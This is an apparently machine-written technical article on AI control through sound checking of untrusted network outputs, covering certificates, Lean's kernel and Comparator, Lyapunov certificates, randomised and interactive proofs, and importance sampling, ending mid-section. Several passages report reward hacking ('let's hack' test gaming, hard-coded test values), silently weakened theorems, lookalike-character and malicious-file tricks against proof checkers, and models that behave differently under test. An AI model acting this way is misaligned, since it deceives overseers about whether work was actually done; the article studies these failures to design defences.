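# Systems in which an untrusted neural network proposes and a sound procedure decides

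## Background: separating the search for an answer from the decision to accept it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numerical parameters, often billions of them, adjusted by an automated training process. The most capable networks now write software, prove theorems and carry out long sequences of actions. They also make mistakes, and training may leave a network with aims that its makers never intended. Researchers cannot yet look inside a network and establish that it has neither fault, so people cannot rely on its output on that basis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the mechanisms within networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that computer scientists cannot give robust,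 quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

Testing gives only partial assurance of how a network will behave. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) noted in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also noted that someone could use cryptography to plant a hidden trigger in a network that testers would find very hard to detect. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior in use.

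One response is to leave the network unexplained and instead trust a separate procedure that is simple enough for people to examine. The network may only suggest answers, and the procedure judges each suggestion and discards the ones that fail. Dalrymple and colleagues pointed out that this approach can provide a guarantee even if the AI system stays uninterpretable, because the evidence can concern its output alone. In what follows, the untrusted network is the *proposer*, each suggestion is a *candidate*, and the trusted procedure is the *decider*.

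### An example from 1903

The division of labour is much older than neural networks, and a famous piece of hand calculation shows how it works. In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents for which he took 2^p − 1 to be prime, and 67 was on it. Édouard Lucas, working in the late nineteenth century, announced that his calculations indicated otherwise. Lucas had a method for telling whether such a number is prime, but the method does not produce factors, so a reader who doubted the announcement had to repeat the work. On 31 October 1903 Frank Nelson Cole of Columbia University settled the matter before the American Mathematical Society with one line:

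2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

The search behind that line was long. Cole (1903) explained in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* that any prime factor of 2^67 − 1 must leave a remainder of 1 or 1207 on division by 1608. That rules out most numbers, but someone who tried the rest in order by long division would reach the smaller factor at about the 241,000th attempt. Cole had further conditions that ruled out more candidates. He sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers and found no factor. He then looked for a way to write the number as a difference of two squares, a² − b², which factors as (a − b)(a + b). More conditions on remainders restricted a to values of the form 1,323,536,760x + 1,160,932,384. Setting x = 287 gives a = 381,015,982,504 and b = 380,822,274,783, whose difference and sum are the two factors.

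According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), Cole told the mathematician E. T. Bell in 1911 that the work had taken him "three years of Sundays". The remark is a recollection, and the story of the lecture has changed in the retelling. *How Cole factored 2^67 − 1 in 1903*, by shreevatsa, lists the Sundays and the applause among the details still in doubt. The mathematics does not depend on them. A listener could multiply the nine-digit number by the twelve-digit number in minutes, using 108 single-digit products and some addition, without knowing anything about remainders or trusting Cole.

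Cole's pair of factors is a *certificate*, meaning data supplied with a claim that lets someone check the claim without repeating the search. Lucas's announcement came without one. According to Cole, Lucas had also reported that 2^89 − 1 was composite, but that number is prime. Lucas's readers had no quick way to tell which of his two claims was correct.

Now suppose a network takes Cole's place. The decider receives a number N and a candidate pair (a, b), and accepts if a and b are whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is N. Acceptance proves that N is composite. Two properties of this decider matter, and they place different requirements on the proposer.

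A decider is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a small probability that its designers can state. For the factoring decider, this means that for *every* pair (a, b), if the decider accepts the pair, then N is composite. This guarantee does not depend on any property of the proposer, so it holds whether the pair comes from a brilliant mathematician, a broken machine or an adversary who has studied the decider closely.

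A decider is *complete* if, for every true claim, there exists a candidate that it would accept. In the example, if N is composite, then there exists a pair that the decider will accept. Completeness does not guarantee that a proposer will supply that pair. A poor proposer may never find the factors, and a hostile one may find them and withhold them. A lack of accepted candidates therefore does not show that the claim is false. Cole's fruitless search through sixteen million numbers did not settle whether 2^67 − 1 was prime, and neither would a network that returned only failures.

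The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. Here it consists of the code that multiplies, the hardware that runs it, the value of N that someone typed in, and the mathematical fact that a number with such a pair of factors is composite. The network is outside it. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, by Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof-checking system Lean, makes the same division for software. It describes a kernel of a few thousand lines that checks every step of a proof, with the AI outside the trust boundary. The kernel must still be trusted, but it is short enough for people to read. De Moura also wants independent programmers to rewrite it in other languages, so that a fault in one version shows up as a disagreement with another.

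### Three kinds of guarantee

Factoring is an unusually simple example because each candidate is right or wrong regardless of the others. Other tasks require a fair random draw, or an average over too many possibilities to list. Deciders exist for those tasks too, but they guarantee different things.

**Each accepted candidate is correct.** The factoring decider and the programs that check formal proofs provide this guarantee. It applies to each candidate separately, so the user knows that an accepted candidate meets the criterion regardless of what the proposer did before or does later.

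**Accepted candidates follow a stated distribution exactly.** If the target distribution gives an output x the probability π(x), the decider returns x with probability π(x). This guarantee applies to the whole procedure, so checking each output separately cannot establish it. For example, a computer may need a random 300-digit prime for an encryption key and use an untrusted network to propose candidates. A decider that tests for primality will reject every composite number, but a hostile network can propose the same prime each time, one that an eavesdropper already knows. The decider will accept it because it is prime, even though the resulting key gives no protection. To guarantee the distribution, a decider must control the randomness or know the probability with which each candidate arises, as it does in rejection sampling, which accepts each candidate with a calculated probability.

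**Estimates approach the true value as computing time grows without limit.** Many quantities are averages that a computer can only approximate from samples. Let A be the true value and Aₙ the estimate after n steps. The guarantee is that for any margin ε > 0, the probability that Aₙ misses A by more than ε tends to zero as n grows. Importance sampling, which reweights candidates to correct for a skewed source, usually has this type of guarantee, and so does the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves between candidates by a random acceptance rule. The guarantee sets no limit on how large n must be, so a procedure could satisfy it and still return zero for its first 10³⁰ steps, which is longer than any user could wait.

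Dalrymple and colleagues include part of this contrast in their scale for verifiers, the components that assess whether an AI system is safe. Level 6 is probabilistic inference that converges in the limit, so it would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and formal proof is the case where that probability is zero relative to the world model in use. They held that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above. Yet their definition of a guaranteed safe system also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit, so "guaranteed" covers a wide range of strengths even within their framework. The scale has no separate level for exact sampling.

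The phrase "valid under any proposal" can apply to the results of all three kinds of decider. For a checked factorisation, it describes the particular answer returned. For an exact sampler, it describes the frequencies over many possible runs, and for a convergent estimate, it describes a limit that no run reaches. How much a system protects against a bad network depends largely on which of these guarantees its designers have secured and what they had to assume about the proposals.

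### Hostile proposers and AI control

Engineers usually use "control" to mean regulating a running machine, often through feedback. *AI control* has the narrower meaning of getting useful work from a model that may be hostile without letting it cause harm. *LLM Wardens* (2026), a paper on protecting people from persuasive AI systems, describes it as a subfield of AI safety that develops protocols for potentially misaligned AIs, including ways to detect and prevent unsafe actions or to limit what a model can access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the hard case as a highly capable system that may try to undermine the controls.

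A common tool in this field is a monitor, usually a second AI model that checks the first for signs of misconduct. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that monitors are imperfect and vulnerable to adversarial attack. A sound decider checks only whether the candidate meets the criterion, so it does not need to detect bad intent or assess the proposer at all. Calling a proposer *hostile* means assuming, for the analysis, that it picks its suggestions to make the outcome as bad as the rules allow. The term makes no claim about the proposer's psychology, and any guarantee that holds under this assumption also holds when the proposer makes ordinary errors.

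When the arrangement works, a bad proposer wastes time but does not affect correctness. If a network proposes false factors of a number, each attempt wastes one multiplication. If it proposes nothing, the user is where they would have been without it. If the decider spends half its time checking the network's candidates and the other half on a plain search, the network can at most double the time the plain search would have taken. This bound is little help when the plain search would take centuries.

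All of this depends on conditions that factoring meets and many tasks do not. First, the decider must be able to judge candidates. Multiplication can check a proposed factorization, but no comparable operation can check whether a chatbot's advice is harmful. As Dalrymple and colleagues noted, harm may depend in complicated ways on diverse facts about the real world, and people disagree about borderline cases even when they know the facts. A decider for such a task needs a *world model*, a mathematical description used to predict what an action will do, and that model becomes part of the trusted base.

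Checking an answer must also take less work than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues compared finding a program, together with a proof that it meets its requirements, to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking the proof to confirming that the thing found is a needle. They put the size of a sufficient proof checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. If checking takes as much work as finding, the proposer contributes little. For example, a careful reader who is told that a number is composite, but not given its factors, has to redo the whole calculation.

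The remaining condition is that the criterion must capture what people want, which a better checker cannot ensure. The *Singapore Consensus* recounts a case in which an AI system looked for weaknesses in the way its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the intended problems. De Moura gives a similar example of an AI-written compiler that hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite, and he concludes that proof is the remedy because a proof "cannot be gamed". That is true of the statement proved, but somebody may have chosen the wrong statement, and de Moura himself asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system. The factoring decider has a similar problem if it does not require both numbers to exceed 1. A hostile proposer can then answer with 1 and 2^67 − 1, and the decider will accept because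 the multiplication is correct, even though the answer does not show whether 2^67 − 1 is prime.

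## Checking a certificate from an untrusted source

Cole's factors belong to a large family of certificates. Suppose someone wants to colour 1,000 points with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can be very hard, but if a network finds one, it can output the 1,000 colours, and a short program can check that the two ends of every link differ. Problems of this type belong to a class called *NP*. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives a version of the standard definition. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if there is a checking program M such that the answer for input x is "yes" exactly when some string w, called the certificate, makes M(x, w) = 1. Both the running time of M and the length of w must be bounded by a fixed power of the length of x.

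The definition covers only "yes" answers. A "no" answer means that all 3^1000 possible colourings, about 10^477, fail. Sometimes a proposer can prove this by naming four points that all link to one another, since three colours are not enough for them. But many uncolourable networks contain no such group, and complexity theorists conjecture that no form of short evidence covers every case (in their notation, NP ≠ coNP). For Cole's problem, however, both answers to "is N composite?" can be checked, because prime numbers also have short certificates, as Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975.

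Many of the claims people most want to check are claims of absence, such as the claim that no input crashes a program. A single example cannot establish this, because the claim covers every input. A network can easily certify that a program has a bug, however, by supplying an input that crashes it.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A formal proof can certify a claim about infinitely many cases in a finite text, although for some true statements even the shortest proof is too long to be useful. De Moura's system, Lean, is an example of a program that checks such proofs.

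A network working in Lean writes source text that states a theorem and then gives a proof, often as a series of *tactics*, which are commands that run small programs to fill in the reasoning. A large program called the *elaborator* runs the tactics, interprets the notation and translates the result into a *proof term*, a complete expression in a much simpler language. The kernel reads only this simpler language.

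Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P and Q hold, then Q and P hold" is a function that takes a pair (evidence for P, evidence for Q) and returns it in reverse order. The kernel infers from the function's parts that the input has type "P and Q" and the output has type "Q and P". It then compares the function's type with the type the theorem declares and accepts the proof because they match. If the network had proposed a function that returned the pair in its original order, the kernel would have inferred "if P and Q, then P and Q" and rejected the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own kernel, identifies this comparison as the step that establishes whether a proof is correct.

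Any step before the kernel can therefore contain errors or be carried out by the network. The guide explains that tactics don't need to be trusted, however complicated they are, because they must produce a term for the kernel to check.

The kernel establishes that a term proves the statement it received, so a hostile proposer can exploit any difference between that statement and the one the user wanted. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an AI model that wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in roughly four days, and warns that such models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists subtler tricks, such as redefining a term deep in a library where no referee will look, or replacing a character with one that looks the same, so that the theorem reads as the user expects but means something else. The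 Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a cruder attack, in which a malicious file compromises the computer before the kernel checks anything, because tactics can perform arbitrary actions when they run. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones.

Rute (2025) proposed a remedy on the Lean community's forum: one party writes the theorem, an untrusted agent supplies the proof, and a tool compares the two versions of the statement. Lean's *Comparator* now works this way. The user writes the theorem in a challenge file and leaves the proof blank. Comparator compiles the network's file inside a sandbox, which limits what the code can touch, and exports the result as plain data. It checks that every definition the statement depends on is the same in both files, and that the proof uses only the axioms the user has permitted. Then it replays the whole development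 through the kernel. If every step succeeds, the network has proved the user's statement. The trusted base is the challenge file and the libraries it imports, Comparator and its sandbox, the kernel (where a bug could let a false proof through), and the machine that runs them.

Even this comparison fails for one type of request. Suppose a user wants to know whether a conjecture is true and asks the network to fill in a blank with "true" or "false", then prove that the conjecture is equivalent to its answer. The network can fill the blank with the conjecture itself. Proving that the conjecture is equivalent to itself takes one line, and every check passes. Comparator's documentation gives this example, using the Riemann hypothesis, and tells users to have a further reviewer look at any definition the network supplies.

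Some mathematicians already trust the kernel enough to believe a result without reading its proof. A recent example concerns polytopes, the many-dimensional counterparts of polygons, which have flat sides called facets and corners joined by edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, described in Kalai (2026), *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, held that the shortest path between any two corners of a d-dimensional polytope with n facets has a number of edges bounded by some polynomial in d and n. Kalai had organised an open online collaboration on the problem in 2010. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-produced disproof that had passed Lean's check. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, wrote that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

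Nobody can check this result the way Cole's audience checked his. Huiberts, relying on an AI model's reading of the paper, gave the dimension of the smallest polytope in the construction as 10^(10^19), so no one can write the counterexample down and count its edges. The certificate therefore has to be a proof about the polytope. Before relying on it, an expert still has to confirm that the Lean definitions of "polytope", "facet" and "diameter" match the ones in the conjecture, but can do this by reading the statement, without reading the proof itself.

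### Learned certificates for control systems

Engineers also deal with claims about every case, such as that a drone will recover from any tilt below 30 degrees, or that a robot arm will never reach the space where a person stands. Simulations can test only finitely many starting states, but in 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov found a kind of certificate that covers every starting state.

Write the state of the machine as x, and suppose it changes according to dx/dt = f(x), with a resting point at x = 0. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns a number to each state, somewhat like a store of energy that drains away. Within some region around the resting point it must satisfy three conditions:

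- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x
- ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every other x, which means that V falls along every path

If the conditions hold, they guarantee stability on any closed, bounded set inside the region that consists of the states with V(x) ≤ c for some level c. We then know, without computing any paths, that every path starting in this set stays in it and approaches the resting point.

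There is no general method for finding V, but a neural network trained on sampled states can propose a candidate. A solver then searches the whole region for a state where the candidate violates one of the conditions. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data, and the retrained network proposes a new candidate. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the candidate is a valid certificate.

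A damped spring gives a simple example of this loop. Its position x and velocity y satisfy dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x − y. Suppose the network first proposes V = x² + y². The rate of change of V is 2xy + 2y(−x − y) = −2y², which is zero at (1, 0), where the spring is fully stretched and momentarily still. The third condition requires V to strictly decrease, so the solver returns (1, 0) as a counterexample. Suppose the network then proposes V = x² + xy + y². Its rate of change is −x² − xy − y², which equals −V. Since V = (x + y/2)² + 3y²/4, it is positive everywhere except at the origin. All the conditions hold, and the spring settles from any starting state.

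When V is a neural network, this algebra is too complicated to do by eye. One type of solver divides the region into small boxes, computes a guaranteed bound on the rate of change within each box, and subdivides any box where the bound is inconclusive. Dense sampling cannot replace this step, because a violation may lie between two samples, and a hostile proposer would put it there. Close to the resting point, V and its rate of change both shrink towards zero, and numerical bounds often cannot distinguish them from zero. Engineers therefore commonly exclude a small ball around that point and prove only that every path enters the ball.

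A *barrier function* B certifies that a system never reaches an unsafe state. B must be at most zero at every permitted starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and falling wherever it equals zero. B would have to rise through zero on any path from a permitted start to an unsafe state, but it is always falling at zero, so no such path exists. The same loop of proposal and counterexample can find B. The certificate covers a fixed controller before it runs, whereas a runtime shield checks each action as the controller proposes it.

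The trusted base includes the solver and the equation f, but not the network that proposed V or B. The equation is a world model, so a certificate for a spring with one amount of friction gives no assurance about a spring with less.

### Checking with random numbers

A decider with a small, known chance of error can sometimes work far faster than one with none. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a famous example in 1977. Suppose a proposer gives C as the product of two matrices A and B, and all three are square tables of whole numbers with n = 10,000 rows. Computing the product by the schoolbook method takes n³ = 10^12 multiplications, and even faster methods take far more work than Freivalds's check.

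Freivalds's test uses a random column vector r with 10,000 entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The decider computes Br, then A(Br), then Cr, and accepts if A(Br) = Cr. Each of these three products takes n² = 10^8 multiplications, so one round takes about 3 × 10^8.

If C is correct, the test always passes. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry D_ij in some row i and column j. The test passes only if Dr = 0, so row i of D times r must be zero. With the other entries of r fixed, switching the j-th entry between 0 and 1 changes this product by D_ij, so at most one of the two values makes it zero. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. After 20 rounds with fresh random vectors, that probability is at most 2^−20, or about one in a million. The 20 rounds take 6 × 10^9 multiplications, less than one hundredth of the work of recomputing the product.

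The bound holds for every wrong C, even one an adversary designed with full knowledge of the test, provided that C was produced without access to r. If the first two entries of r were both 1, a proposer with access to them could add 1 to the first entry in a row of C and subtract 1 from the second, and the errors would cancel. The random number generator is therefore part of the trusted base, and the decider must draw r only after receiving C. The arithmetic must also be exact, because rounding can make a correct product fail and a tolerance for rounding error can let a wrong one pass.

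The one-in-a-million bound applies to a single wrong matrix, so a hostile proposer that may submit a million of them could have a better than even chance of getting one through. With 60 rounds, the chance that any of the million passes falls below one in a trillion, and checking each matrix takes under 2% of the computation needed to recompute the product. A designer should therefore choose the number of rounds based on the total number of attempts the proposer will ever get.

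### Interactive proofs

In Freivalds's test the proposer sends one message. In an *interactive proof* the decider also asks questions, chosen at random so that the proposer cannot prepare for them. (The literature calls the proposer the prover and the decider the verifier.) *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines soundness for such a proof to mean that even a proposer with unlimited computing power can get a false claim accepted with probability at most δ, taken over the decider's random choices.

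The *sumcheck protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced around 1990, is the basis of many interactive proofs. It checks the sum of a polynomial over all the ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 30 variables the sum has about a billion terms, but the decider evaluates the polynomial at only one point.

Two variables are enough to see how it works. Let g(x, y) = x²y + 2x + 3y, with all arithmetic modulo the prime 101, so that only remainders on division by 101 count. The four values of g are 0, 2, 3 and 6, and the proposer claims that they add up to 11. The protocol then runs as follows:

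1. The proposer sends a polynomial in one variable, s₁(X) = X² + 4X + 3, and claims that it equals g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The decider checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The decider draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and computes s₁(5) = 48. The proposer now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 48.
3. The proposer sends s₂(Y) = 28Y + 10 and claims that it equals g(5, Y). The decider checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 10 + 38 = 48.
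4. The decider draws another random number, say 7. It computes s₂(7) = 206, which is 4 modulo 101, and then evaluates g(5, 7) itself. The result is also 4, so the decider accepts.

Suppose instead that the proposer claims a sum of 12. The true s₁ would fail the first check, so the proposer has to send a different polynomial, such as X² + 5X + 3. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points, so they differ at the decider's random number with probability at least 99/101. At 5, the false polynomial gives 53 and the true one gives 48, so the proposer now has to defend a new false claim with one variable fewer. In the second round it must send a false polynomial of degree 1, which agrees with the true one at no more than one point. If the decider's second number misses that point, the final evaluation of g shows that the claim is false. The total chance that the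 decider accepts the false sum is at most 2/101 + 1/101, or about 3%.

The error is at most vd/p, where v is the number of variables, d is the maximum degree of each variable, and p is a prime. A larger prime makes the error tiny with little extra work. With 30 variables of degree 3 and p = 2^61 − 1, the error is below 2^−54.

Sumcheck supplies evidence for the "no" answers that NP leaves out. Writing "a and b" as ab and "not a" as 1 − a turns a logical formula into a polynomial that is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Its sum over all settings of the variables therefore counts the settings that make the formula true. A proposer can show that no setting works, without listing any, by proving that this count is zero. The prime p must exceed the number of settings, or a nonzero count that is a multiple of p would look like zero. In 1992, Adi Shamir extended the method to prove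 IP = PSPACE, which states that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a power of the input's length, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

The theorem assumes a proposer with unlimited computing power, which no neural network has. In a *doubly efficient* interactive proof, as Chen and colleagues define it, the honest proposer runs in polynomial time and the decider in close to the time needed to read the input, while soundness still holds against dishonest proposers with unlimited power. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built such a proof for computations laid out as a circuit with S gates in D layers. The protocol starts from a claim about the output and uses sumcheck to reduce it to a claim about the layer below, then the next, until it reaches the input, which the decider can read. For an error of 2^−σ, the decider's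 time is proportional to σ(n + D · polylog S), where n is the length of the input and polylog S is a power of the logarithm of S. This is much less work than evaluating the circuit when the circuit is wide and shallow, but little or no less when each step has to wait for the one before. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) gives the proposer's overhead, for this protocol and a later refinement, as a constant or logarithmic factor over the computation itself.

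### When the computation consults a person

These protocols need a complete mathematical description of the computation. Many tasks lack one, because at some steps the right answer is whatever a person would judge it to be. Theorists model such a step as a query to an *oracle*, which returns answers but whose workings nobody can inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that may query an arbitrary oracle.

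The worked example suggests why. The sum involved only zeros and ones, but the decider's last step was to evaluate g at (5, 7). If g depended on a person's judgments, the only questions to ask that person would be numbered 0 and 1, so the decider could not ask question 5. Chen and colleagues cite a more general obstacle, which Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025. If the result of a computation depends on every oracle answer being correct, the decider has to check them all, so the proposer saves it no work.

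One response is *debate*, in which two AI models argue opposite sides before a judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the computation is. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they show that a single untrusted proposer is enough if either of two conditions holds.

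The first condition is that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In the simplest protocol, the proposer runs the computation, records every question and answer, and sends the decider a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to the record. The proposer then proves interactively that the computation accepts, given the recorded answers. The decider picks 2/ε entries at random, has the proposer reveal them, and checks them against the real oracle. If more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are false, the sample misses all of them with probability at most 1/e², about 14%, and repeated runs lower this further. If fewer are false, the output is still correct because the computation is robust. For ε = 1%, the decider makes 200 oracle queries per run, regardless of the record's length.

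The second condition is that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree that the decider can query at any point, including points such as (5, 7). One oracle query is then enough. A standard conversion puts any database in this form, but someone the user trusts has to perform it. It is harder to see how to do this when the oracle is a person.

For robust computations, one version is sound even against a proposer with unlimited computing power, but it requires more work from the decider than the version above. The earlier version and the protocol for low-degree oracles are sound only against polynomial-time proposers, because a proposer that could break the cryptography could change its record later. Both therefore add an assumption to the trusted base, that certain mathematical problems are hard.

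Robustness is a demanding condition, and the paper's leading example does not meet it. Chen and colleagues begin with a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If one of 1,000 passages is bad, the contract is unacceptable, but changing the one answer about that passage makes it look acceptable. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority, but this does not help with the contract. If m people judge each passage, a proposer can hide the bad passage by falsifying about m/2 of the 1,000m answers, or one in 2,000. So ε must be below 1/2,000, and the decider must ask more than 4,000 questions, when one person could have judged every passage with 1,000. The result suits tasks in which many judgments each contribute a little, such as an overall score. Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks are robust and how to verify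 a task that the user cannot describe as a computation.

### Models that prove their own answers

A proof system is useful only if the network can produce the proofs. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum addressed this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), which introduced *self-proving models*. These models learn to give an answer and then prove to a fixed, human-written decider that the answer is correct.

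For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 should answer 18, and it can add the coefficients 4 and −5 as proof. The decider checks that 18 divides both inputs and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18. A model that has learned only to give answers may be right nearly every time and still be unable to supply the coefficients.

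Chen and colleagues describe the guarantee as standard soundness with a relaxed, distributional form of completeness, meaning that the model's success rate is an average over some distribution of questions. If a self-proving model succeeds on 99% of questions, the decider rejects its output on the other 1%, so the user knows which answers lack a proof. With an ordinary model that is right 99% of the time, the user can't tell which answers are wrong. If the questions change and the self-proving model succeeds less often, the user sees more rejections but no more errors than before. The method applies only to questions for which people already have a proof system.

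A parallel line of research trains the decider as well. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) trained one network to convince and another to reach the correct verdict, aiming for a protocol that would be useful even if it was not mathematically sound. The game had dysfunctional solutions when the proposer moved first, and desirable ones when the decider moved first or both moved at once. This matches the definition of soundness, which fixes the decider's rule before considering every possible proposer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also uses learned deciders, and contrasts them with the hand-crafted one in self-proving models. A learned decider can handle questions that have no written proof system. But it puts a neural network back into the trusted base, and training against one proposer does not show that the decider would withstand all others.

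*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates finding an answer from making it checkable. A fixed solver model produces the answer, and a second model learns to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a decider can check, without changing the final answer. The paper also argues that checkability should be defined separately from correctness, since a model may answer some questions wrongly and still give sound, checkable proofs for others.

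The decider may also be a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that the classical theory assumes the decider is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, while a human reviewer makes mistakes. It also examines whether each earlier guarantee bounds false acceptance for every proposer or only the average error over a set of tasks. If a reviewer tends to overlook one kind of error, a hostile proposer can commit that kind every time, so a low error rate measured on ordinary mistakes gives no protection against it.

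## Importance sampling: correcting a bad proposal with weights

Certificates settle individual claims, but estimating an average, such as the probability of a power cut, requires a representative sample of the possibilities. An untrusted network can skew the sample by suggesting some possibilities too often and others too rarely. *Importance sampling* keeps the skewed sample and corrects the estimate by giving less weight to candidates the network suggests too often and more to those it suggests too rarely.

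### The identity

Suppose a system has three possible outcomes. The *target distribution* gives their true probabilities, but the decider draws from a *proposal distribution* that a network has chosen. The *importance weight* of an outcome is its target probability divided by its proposal probability.

| Outcome | Target p | Proposal q | Weight w = p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 |
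| B | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 |

A user estimating the probability of C will see it in only 5% of draws. Counting each appearance four times gives an average of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, which is the correct probability.

The same correction works for any quantity f(x), such as one that equals 1 for C and 0 otherwise. Let μ be its average under the target. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

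μ = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) = Σ q(x) w(x) f(x)

The last sum is the average of w(x)f(x) under the proposal. The decider can therefore draw x₁, …, xₙ from q and compute

Î = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)

Each term has expected value μ, so their average does too, for every n. Statisticians call such an estimator *unbiased*. The proposal cancels out of the expected value, which is what "valid under any proposal" means for importance sampling.

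The expected value is an average over all possible runs. With ten draws from the proposal above, C fails to appear in about 60% of runs, which makes the estimate of its probability 0. If C appears once, the estimate is 0.4, and if it appears twice, 0.8. The estimates average 0.2 over all possible runs, although no single run of ten draws can return that value.

### When the target is known only up to a constant

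The target probabilities themselves are often too hard to compute. In Bayesian statistics, the target is the *posterior*, the distribution of unknown quantities given the data. Each possibility's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under it. Turning these products into probabilities requires dividing by their sum over all possibilities, which is usually too large to compute.

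Suppose the user knows only that the three target probabilities are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2. Dividing these numbers by the proposal probabilities gives weights of 6.25, 20 and 40, all ten times too large. The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the total weight:

Ĵ = Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ)

The unknown factor of ten appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. But a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. With a single draw, the weight also cancels, so the expected estimate for C is 0.05, the proposal's uncorrected figure. With two draws, it is about 0.082. Elvira, Martino and Robert explained in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) that the bias typically shrinks like 1/n while the random error shrinks like 1/√n, so the bias matters mainly in short runs. With 1,000 draws in this example, the bias is about 0.0005 and the typical random error is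 about 0.023.

### How much a weighted sample is worth

Unequal weights waste draws, because a few heavy candidates dominate the result. The usual measure of this waste is the *effective sample size*, the number of direct draws from the target that the weighted sample appears to be worth. Its formula is (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². In a long run, the effective share of the draws approaches the squared mean weight divided by the mean squared weight. In the example the mean weight is 1 and the mean squared weight is

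0.8 × 0.625² + 0.15 × 2² + 0.05 × 4² = 1.7125

The effective share is therefore 1/1.7125, or about 58%, and 1,000 weighted draws appear to be worth about 584 direct ones.

This figure can mislead because the formula ignores f. When estimating the probability of C, the unbiased estimator has a variance of 0.76/n, compared with 0.16/n for direct sampling, so each draw from the proposal is worth 0.21 direct draws. For the probability of A, the variance is 0.0625/n, compared with 0.25/n, so each draw is worth 4 direct draws. The variance for A is lower than with direct sampling because the proposal draws A more often than the target does.

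Owen (2018), in the lecture *Monte Carlo*, gave a larger example, a simulated software project planned to take 15 days. He wanted to estimate the probability that it would take more than 70. He first quadrupled the average length of every task in the proposal. With 10,000 draws, the effective sample size was 4.9, and one draw carried 43% of the weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path and took 200,000 draws. The effective sample size was 7,470, under 4% of the draws, but the variance was about 1,200 times lower than without importance sampling.

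Elvira and colleagues listed further defects in the formula. It never returns less than 1, even when the variance is infinite. After a resampling step, which copies high-weight candidates and drops low-weight ones, it returns n, even if all n candidates are copies of the same one. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) compared a range of alternative formulas, but these too take only the weights as input. A decider that accepts results with a high effective sample size therefore relies on a number that a bad proposal can inflate.

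The *KL divergence* measures the mismatch differently, as the average logarithm of the weight under the target. In the example it is

0.5 ln 0.625 + 0.3 ln 2 + 0.2 ln 4 ≈ 0.25

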